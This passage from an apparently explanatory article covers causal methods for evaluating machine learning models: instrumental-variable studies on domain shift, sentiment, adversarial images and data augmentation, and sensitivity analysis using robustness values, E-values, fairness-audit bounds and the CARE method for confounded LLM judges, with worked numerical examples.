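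The instrument is doubtful. Nothing connects a particular cartoon with a particular photograph, so Yuan and colleagues pair images that have the same label. In their graph, the hidden confounder affects the label, which makes the label a collider. Pairing by label can therefore correlate the cartoon with the photograph's confounder, which violates the independence assumption. The first stage makes the features of same-label images from different domains more alike, much as Veitch and colleagues' conditional penalty does with predictions. This may explain the improvement even if the instrument is invalid.

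Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that an animal's shape and its background may not be independent, although they assume so in their graph, because lambs usually stand on grass.

### Random changes to text

*Causal Intervention Improves Implicit Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies reviews that imply an opinion without stating it. A review might call the food "definitely good" and only hint that the price is too high, and a model that relies on the word "good" would misjudge the reviewer's opinion of the price. The suspected cause is the sentence, the outcome is the sentiment, and the confounder is the presence of explicit sentiment words. The instrument is a random change to the sentence, such as swapping, deleting or inserting words, or replacing them with synonyms.

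Because neural networks are not linear, Wang and colleagues estimate how much each kind of change scales the network's internal representation of a sentence, instead of computing the Wald ratio. They then penalize predictions that do not scale in proportion. The table gives F1 scores on reviews with implicit sentiment. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Training method | Restaurants | Laptops |
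|---|---|---|
| Original sentences only | 64.04 | 69.71 |
| With 4 altered copies of each sentence | 64.04 | 63.43 |
| With 8 altered copies | 50.94 | 69.71 |
| With 16 altered copies | 52.81 | 65.71 |
| With the instrumental-variable penalty | 69.66 | 78.29 |

Wang and colleagues found that adding the altered sentences to the training data without the penalty did not help, so the gain came from the penalty. However, the random changes are not a valid instrument, because they can delete or replace the sentiment words that are supposed to be the confounder, which violates independence.

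### Adversarial images

An adversarial example is an image with tiny changes, invisible to people, that make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) treats the altered image's internal features as the suspected cause and the features that support the correct label as the outcome. The instrument is the difference between the altered image's features and the original's.

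They are unusual in checking all three conditions. For relevance, they report correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 between the instrument and the altered features, although some correlation is inevitable because the altered features are the original ones plus the instrument. For exclusion, they feed the instrument alone into the rest of the network and get 0.0% accuracy, which they take to mean that it carries no useful information. But two of their three datasets have ten classes, so an uninformative input should give about 10% accuracy. A score of zero suggests that the instrument systematically leads the network to wrong labels.

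Kim and colleagues defend the independence assumption by citing the success of training on adversarial examples, but that success does not test the assumption directly. The attack computes its changes from the image and its correct label, so the instrument is far from random.

Training networks to use the estimated features made them more robust. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one network's accuracy under a strong attack rose from 45.6% to 49.5%. With another training method, the same network's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.3% to 83.7%.

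### Data augmentation as an incomplete instrument

Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the data whose correct answers stay the same, such as rotated photographs of cats. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) explains why the angle of rotation cannot identify the effect of the image on the label, even though it seems to satisfy all three conditions. The angle is random, changes the image and affects the label only through the image.

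Rotation does not change the label, so the numerator of the Wald estimator is zero. For a single cause such as length, a zero would be informative, because it would mean that length had no effect on the cases moved. An image has thousands of pixels, and rotation shows only that turning it has no effect. Many different relations between the rest of the image and the label fit the data equally well. Akbar and colleagues therefore call the angle "IV-like" and combine two errors:

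minimize (instrumental-variable error) + α · (ordinary prediction error).

The first term favours models consistent with the random changes, and the second favours those among them that predict best. Akbar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a linear model trained this way has no more confounding bias than one trained in the standard way. It has less only if the augmentation changes spurious features, so someone must suspect that a feature such as colour is spurious before choosing to alter it.

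In simulations, plain instrumental-variable regression was unstable and generally did badly, while the combined method did better than augmentation alone. The advantage disappeared when the random changes were very small or very large. Akbar and colleagues also tested a physical device in which a camera recorded an image on a screen and a sensor measured its light. A hidden controller operated two lamps, one shining on the camera and one on the sensor. The combined method came closest to the true relation. This is stronger evidence than a higher accuracy score, because the researchers could estimate the true relation by measuring the confounder.

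### Proposals for training language models

Frauen and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Xia and co-authors as an example of using instruments in alignment, the stage of training that adapts a language model to human preferences. The language model is the suspected cause and its text is the outcome. The pretraining data and the prompts are confounders, because they contain associations that lead to stereotyped or toxic text. The instrument is the reward model that scores the text during training. Its independence from the confounders is questionable, since reward models learn from human ratings and text that may contain the same stereotypes.

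*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends instruments for preference data in which ratings correlate with length, bullet points and a confident tone. Instruments remove the influence of hidden common causes but not of mediators, and in the paper's own graph these features are mediators between the response and the reward model's estimate. An instrument that shifted the whole response would also shift its length and tone, so the estimated effect would still include their influence.

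### Instruments for benchmarks themselves

None of these proposals measures how much a benchmark's labels or verdicts depend on a suspicious feature. One likely reason is that researchers can often edit the feature directly, which requires fewer assumptions. Instruments are more useful for logs and public arenas, where a researcher cannot randomize the cause but can randomize something that influences it.

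Language models can suggest candidate instruments, but their judgment of validity is unreliable. Sheth and colleagues asked GPT-4o for instruments in five cases from economics, health and politics, and in four of them it proposed the known discredited instrument. In *Mining Causality* (2024), GPT-5's validity ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with experts' ratings.

Evaluations already contain several kinds of randomness. For example, arenas can show two replies in random order. The order does not change the replies' length or content, so it fails the relevance condition as an instrument for either. Its effect on the verdict is position bias, which researchers can measure directly.

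Random assignment of models also allows a direct comparison without an instrument. The assigned model is not a valid instrument for reply length, because models also differ in accuracy, tone and many other ways that affect the verdict. Random prompt variants are more credible instruments if they differ only in the requested length and pass the exclusion checks.

The best case for an instrument may be a service that lets users choose a model, where the difficulty of the work can be an unmeasured confounder. The service could list the models in random order and use that order as the instrument. Suppose that listing the large model first raises its share of queries from 30% to 50%, and raises the overall success rate from 61% to 63%. The Wald estimate is 2/0.2 = 10 points in the large model's favour. Exclusion is plausible because the order should affect whether an answer works only by changing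 which model gives it. The estimate applies only to queries for which the order changed the user's choice, so it does not cover the hardest jobs of a programmer who always picks the large model for them.

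## Judging how much an unmeasured confounder could change a result

Many logs contain no usable instrumental variable and record only some of the confounders. An analyst can still adjust for the measured confounders and then calculate how strong an unmeasured one would have to be to overturn the result. This calculation, called a sensitivity analysis, does not correct the estimate.

### Impact times imbalance

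Suppose a log contains 102 graded replies, half from a large model and half from a small one. The large model's average grade is 6 points higher on a scale of 100, with a standard error of 2. Nobody recorded how hard the prompts were. If difficulty is the only confounder, the error in the 6-point lead is

bias = γ · δ,

where γ is the difference in grade between hard and easy prompts answered by the same model, and δ is the difference between the two models' shares of hard prompts. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, describe this omitted-variable bias as the confounder's impact times its imbalance.

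If hard prompts lower the grade by 12 points and make up 20% of the large model's prompts and 50% of the small model's, the bias is (−12) × (0.2 − 0.5) = 3.6 points. The large model's true lead would be 2.4 points instead of the observed 6. If 70% of the small model's prompts were hard, the bias would be 6 points and the lead would disappear.

In the earlier log of 2,000 queries, where difficulty was recorded, the formula gives the same answer as stratifying by difficulty. The two models' shares of hard queries differed by 80 percentage points, and hard queries lowered success by an average of 42.5 points, so the bias against the large model was 0.8 × 42.5 = 34 points. Subtracting its raw deficit of 21.5 points from 34 gives its adjusted lead of 12.5 points.

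*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) notes that researchers often reason only about the direction of the bias. Sometimes that is enough. For example, if a router sends harder prompts to the large model and the large model still scores higher, unrecorded difficulty has made its lead look smaller than it is.

When the direction of the bias is unknown or unfavourable, its size matters, but the impact γ and the imbalance δ are hard to reason about. Difficulty has no natural unit, and doubling its scale would halve γ and double δ. Several hidden variables may also act together.

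### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett avoid the problem of units by measuring a confounder's strength as two shares. R²_D is the share of the variation in the treatment (here, which model answered) that the confounder explains after the analyst has accounted for the measured variables. R²_Y is the share of the variation in the outcome that it explains after the analyst has accounted for the measured variables and the treatment. The size of the bias is

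|bias| = SE · √df · √( R²_Y · R²_D / (1 − R²_D) ),

where SE is the standard error of the estimate and df is the degrees of freedom, the number of observations minus the number of coefficients in the regression.

The robustness value is the strength at which a confounder with equal shares would bring the estimate to zero. With f = t/√df, where t is the estimate divided by its standard error, it equals

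RV = ½ · ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² ).

In the log of 102 replies, the t-statistic is 6/2 = 3 with 100 degrees of freedom, so f = 0.3 and the robustness value is about 26%. A confounder that explains less than 26% of the remaining variation in both the choice of model and the grades cannot bring the estimate to zero. Prompt difficulty, which removed the whole lead above, was about this strong. With hard prompts making up 20% of one model's prompts and 70% of the other's, difficulty explains 25% of the variation in which model answered and 27% of the remaining variation in grades.

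A confounder that explained all the remaining variation in grades would need to explain only 8.3% of the variation in the choice of model to reduce the estimate to zero. A weaker confounder, explaining 9.6% of the variation in each, could leave the estimate positive but no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

Collecting more data does not make an estimate more resistant to confounding. A result with t = 3 has a robustness value of only 3% with 10,000 degrees of freedom, and 0.3% with a million. A small lead on a leaderboard with a million votes can therefore be statistically significant even though a very weak confounder could explain it.

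The calculation also covers several confounders acting together, even non-linearly, if the shares describe the whole group. The formula then gives an upper limit on the bias. The calculation doesn't cover other mistakes, such as adjusting for a collider.

### The E-value

*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) mentions a second summary measure, the E-value of Ding and VanderWeele, alongside the robustness value. It applies to risk ratios. Suppose one model fails on 20% of its prompts and another on 10%, which is a risk ratio of 2. If a hidden feature is at most a times as common among the first model's prompts and makes failure at most b times as likely, it can produce a risk ratio of at most

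ab / (a + b − 1).

The E-value is the value that a and b would both need in order to produce the observed ratio RR. Solving for it gives

E = RR + √( RR · (RR − 1) ).

For a ratio of 2, E = 2 + √2, or about 3.4. The hidden feature would have to be 3.4 times as common among the first model's prompts and make failure 3.4 times as likely. If it were only 2.5 times as common, it would have to make failure six times as likely.

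The E-value depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. In the study of coding agents, maintainers accepted 77.9% of OpenAI Codex's pull requests and 61.6% of Devin's. The ratio of acceptance rates is 1.26, with an E-value of 1.8, but the ratio of rejection rates is 1.74, with an E-value of 2.9. An analyst should therefore say which outcome the E-value refers to, and should not treat a particular value as a pass mark.

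### Comparing the confounder with measured variables

A robustness value of 26% is useful only to someone who can judge whether a confounder that strong is likely. Comparing the unmeasured confounder with a measured variable can help. Statisticians call this benchmarking, but it is unrelated to model benchmarks.

Cinelli and Hazlett demonstrate it with a survey of refugees from Darfur. People who had been injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher than uninjured people on an index of favourable attitudes to peace, which runs from 0 to 1. The robustness value was 13.9%. An unmeasured difference between the two groups, such as wealth, might explain the result. Cinelli and Hazlett argue that, within a village, attackers knew little about individuals beyond what they could see, and that the attackers targeted women for sexual violence. Gender therefore probably influenced who was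 harmed more than any unmeasured variable did.

A confounder as strong as gender would reduce the estimate to 77% of its original size. One twice as strong would reduce it to 55%. One three times as strong would reduce it to 32%, and the estimate would no longer be statistically significant.

Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn in *sensemakr*, a guide to their software for these calculations, that putting the measured variable's own R² values into the bias formula can greatly underestimate the bias. One reason is that the measured variable and the hidden one both affect the treatment. This makes the treatment a collider, so holding it fixed distorts the measured variable's apparent relation to the outcome. Their software calculates limits that allow for this.

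The comparison is only as good as the argument that the measured variable matters more than the unmeasured one. For example, a log of prompts might record their topic but not their difficulty, and an analyst could not easily argue that topic matters more. If users chose the large model because a prompt looked hard, difficulty may be the strongest influence.

### Reporting a range

Instead of giving a single summary number, an analyst can assume a maximum strength for the confounder and report every estimate consistent with that limit. These are the ranges for the 6-point lead, before allowing for sampling error.

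| Maximum share explained, in both model choice and grades | Range for the large model's lead |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 |
| 5% | 5.0 to 7.0 |
| 10% | 3.9 to 8.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 to 10.5 |
| 26% | about 0 to 12 |

A reader who thinks 10% is a reasonable limit can conclude that the large model is better, but a reader who would allow 30% can't. They can then debate which limit is reasonable instead of whether confounding is possible.

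Cinelli and Hazlett's formulas are for linear regression, but analysts of text usually need more flexible models. Veitch and Zaveri (2020), in *Sense and Sensitivity Analysis*, developed a method that works with any model. Their "Austen plot" draws a curve through every combination of an unmeasured confounder's influence on the treatment and on the outcome that would produce a given bias. An analyst can draw one after the main analysis because it needs only the models' predictions. A doubly robust analysis of a router's logs already produces these predictions.

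*Long Story Short* (2021) derives similar limits for causal machine learning. When it estimates how demand responds to price in one example, the robustness values are only about 1 to 2% after allowing for sampling error. According to the paper, unmeasured differences in income could plausibly overturn the result. A flexible model of the measured variables therefore does not make an estimate robust to the unmeasured ones.

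### Fairness audits with imperfect data

The same approach can show how far errors in a dataset could change an evaluation. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, applied it to fairness audits, which compare a model's predictions or errors between groups such as men and women. They considered three problems:

- The label is a proxy, such as a performance review that stands in for the quality of an employee.
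- The data cover only selected people, such as applicants to whom a bank has already lent money.
- The organization's other policies affect the outcome, as when a bank's interest rates affect who repays.

By their count, every realistic dataset they examined had at least one of these problems and about 60% had all three.

The analyst draws a causal graph of the problem and sets a limit on how large the problem can be, such as at most 5% of labels being wrong. A program then searches for the smallest and largest values the fairness measure could take under any causal model consistent with the graph, the data and the limit. The only data it needs are each person's group, label and prediction.

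Even a small limit on the number of wrong labels can leave a wide range of possible false-positive rates. Suppose a group has 1,000 people, of whom 100 are labeled negative, and the model predicts a positive outcome for 10 of those 100. The measured false-positive rate is 10%. If up to 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, all 50 could belong to people who were labeled and predicted positive but are really negative. The true rate would then be 60 out of 150, or 40%. The true rate could also be zero, if the 10 apparent false positives are really positive.

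Fawkes and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on each of 14 datasets, using three types of model and six definitions of fairness. Even small amounts of bias in the data often made the fairness audit uninformative. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, they trained a model to have similar error rates across groups. If up to 5% of labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population were missing, the gap between groups could be as large as the measure allows.

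Demographic parity was the most robust measure. It compares how often each group receives a positive prediction, so it does not depend on the labels. The predictive-parity measures, which compare how often a given prediction is correct in each group, were the most fragile.

These are worst cases, in which the errors fall where they distort the result most. A wide range therefore means that the model may be fair, but the data are not enough to show it. Further assumptions can narrow the range. For COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Fawkes and colleagues assumed that everyone recorded as reoffending had done so, and that among people in the same group who reoffended, being caught was unrelated to the model's prediction. Together these assumptions determine the false-negative rate exactly, however many offences went unrecorded. Fawkes and colleagues warn that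 an unrealistic assumption can create a false sense of security, and advise analysts to begin with as few assumptions as possible.

### Estimating hidden factors shared by LLM judges

In May 2026, Frauen and colleagues wrote that adapting sensitivity analysis to the evaluation of language models was still largely an open problem. The standard robustness value applies to one treatment in a linear regression, whereas a leaderboard may compare dozens of models through pairwise votes.

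When several LLM judges score the same replies, researchers can instead try to estimate the hidden factor. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, start from the fact that judges often share a bias, such as a preference for long replies. This bias confounds their scores, and averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose each judge's score has an individual error and a shared error, each with variance 1. The average of 20 judges then has an error variance of 1.05, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 1.

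The simpler version of the method, CARE-SVD, has four steps:

1. Calculate how each pair of judges' scores vary together when the other judges' scores are held fixed.
2. Separate these relations into a few direct links between particular judges and a small number of patterns shared by many judges.
3. Treat the strongest shared pattern as quality and the others as confounders.
4. Combine the scores, giving more weight to judges that follow the quality pattern closely.

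This version assumes that the scores follow a joint normal distribution, that the hidden factors are independent of one another, and that quality and the confounders affect the judges in clearly different patterns. A second version, CARE-Tensor, treats quality and the confounder as yes-or-no variables. It sorts the judges into three groups whose scores should be independent once both hidden variables are known. It then uses how scores vary across all three groups at once, which can reveal factors that comparing judges in pairs cannot.

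Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on 12 public datasets, with 11 to 20 small language models as judges. On all six datasets with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD came closest to the reference ratings. The table shows the average error for four of those datasets, each on its own scale.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Simple average | CARE-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.923 | 1.037 | 0.694 |
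| Scientific peer reviews | 2.608 | 2.274 | 1.957 |
| UltraFeedback (chatbot replies) | 0.851 | 0.686 | 0.623 |
| Summaries | 1.417 | 1.394 | 1.325 |

The paper's headline figure, a 26.8% reduction in error, compares CARE-SVD with a majority vote on UltraFeedback. Compared with the simple average, CARE-SVD reduced error by 9% on UltraFeedback and by 5 to 33% across the six datasets.

The other six datasets required a choice between two options, and on five of them either CARE-SVD or CARE-Tensor was the most accurate method. But the wrong version could do worse than a simple average. On SHP, a set of human preferences, CARE-Tensor was right 69.5% of the time and the simple average 63.4%, while CARE-SVD was the worst of all the methods at 54.3%. The method itself does not need correct answers, but Zhao and colleagues chose its settings by performance on a validation set of 15% of the data,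 so someone with no trusted ratings might get worse results.

Another experiment added two simple programs as judges, one of which responded to length. CARE-SVD found a second factor that strongly influenced this program and one of the language models but barely influenced the two human raters. This is good evidence that the method can isolate a length bias that mainly affects a few judges.

A bias that affects most of the judges is harder to isolate. The scores contain shared patterns, but they alone don't identify which one is quality, so step 3 relies on quality being the strongest. In a simulation where most of the judges' measurements depended only on the confounder, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance as the confounder became stronger. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but it had been given the correct grouping of the judges and used a small validation set to identify quality.

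CARE models the hidden factor and gives a single corrected score, which can be wrong without any warning if the strongest pattern is a shared preference for long replies. A small set of human ratings can help with this, CARE's main weakness, because researchers can check which factor best agrees with people. A bound doesn't require assumptions about the number of hidden factors or how they affect each judge, but it gives only a range, which may be too wide to rank two models.

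### Are plausible strengths just guesses?

A critic could object that sensitivity analysis replaces one untestable assumption with another. Instead of assuming there is no hidden confounding, the analyst must decide how much is plausible. *Challenges in Statistics* notes that using measures such as the robustness value usually requires judging the size of the bias directly.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that there are many ways to define the importance of a hidden variable relative to the measured ones, each leading to a different robustness check. An analyst could therefore try several checks and report only the most reassuring result.

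Some measures can mislead even when the analyst's guess is right. Economists often use "Oster's delta", which is how important the hidden variables would have to be, relative to the measured ones, for the true effect to be exactly zero. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022) shows that whenever this number is large, much weaker hidden variables could reverse the sign of the effect, because the corrected estimate can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero.

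A robustness value cannot establish that a result is sound, but an analyst who reports only the adjusted estimate is also guessing that the hidden confounding is zero. A stated limit is easier to criticise, because someone who knows how a router works can judge whether a gap between 20% and 70% in the share of hard prompts is realistic, even if they have no opinion about an R² of 26%.

Analysts of model logs can also measure part of what they would otherwise guess. They could have people rate the difficulty of 200 randomly chosen prompts from the logs, then use the ratings to estimate the difference in difficulty between the models' prompts and the effect of difficulty on the grades. They would then have to guess only about what the raters could not see, such as the state of a programmer's files.
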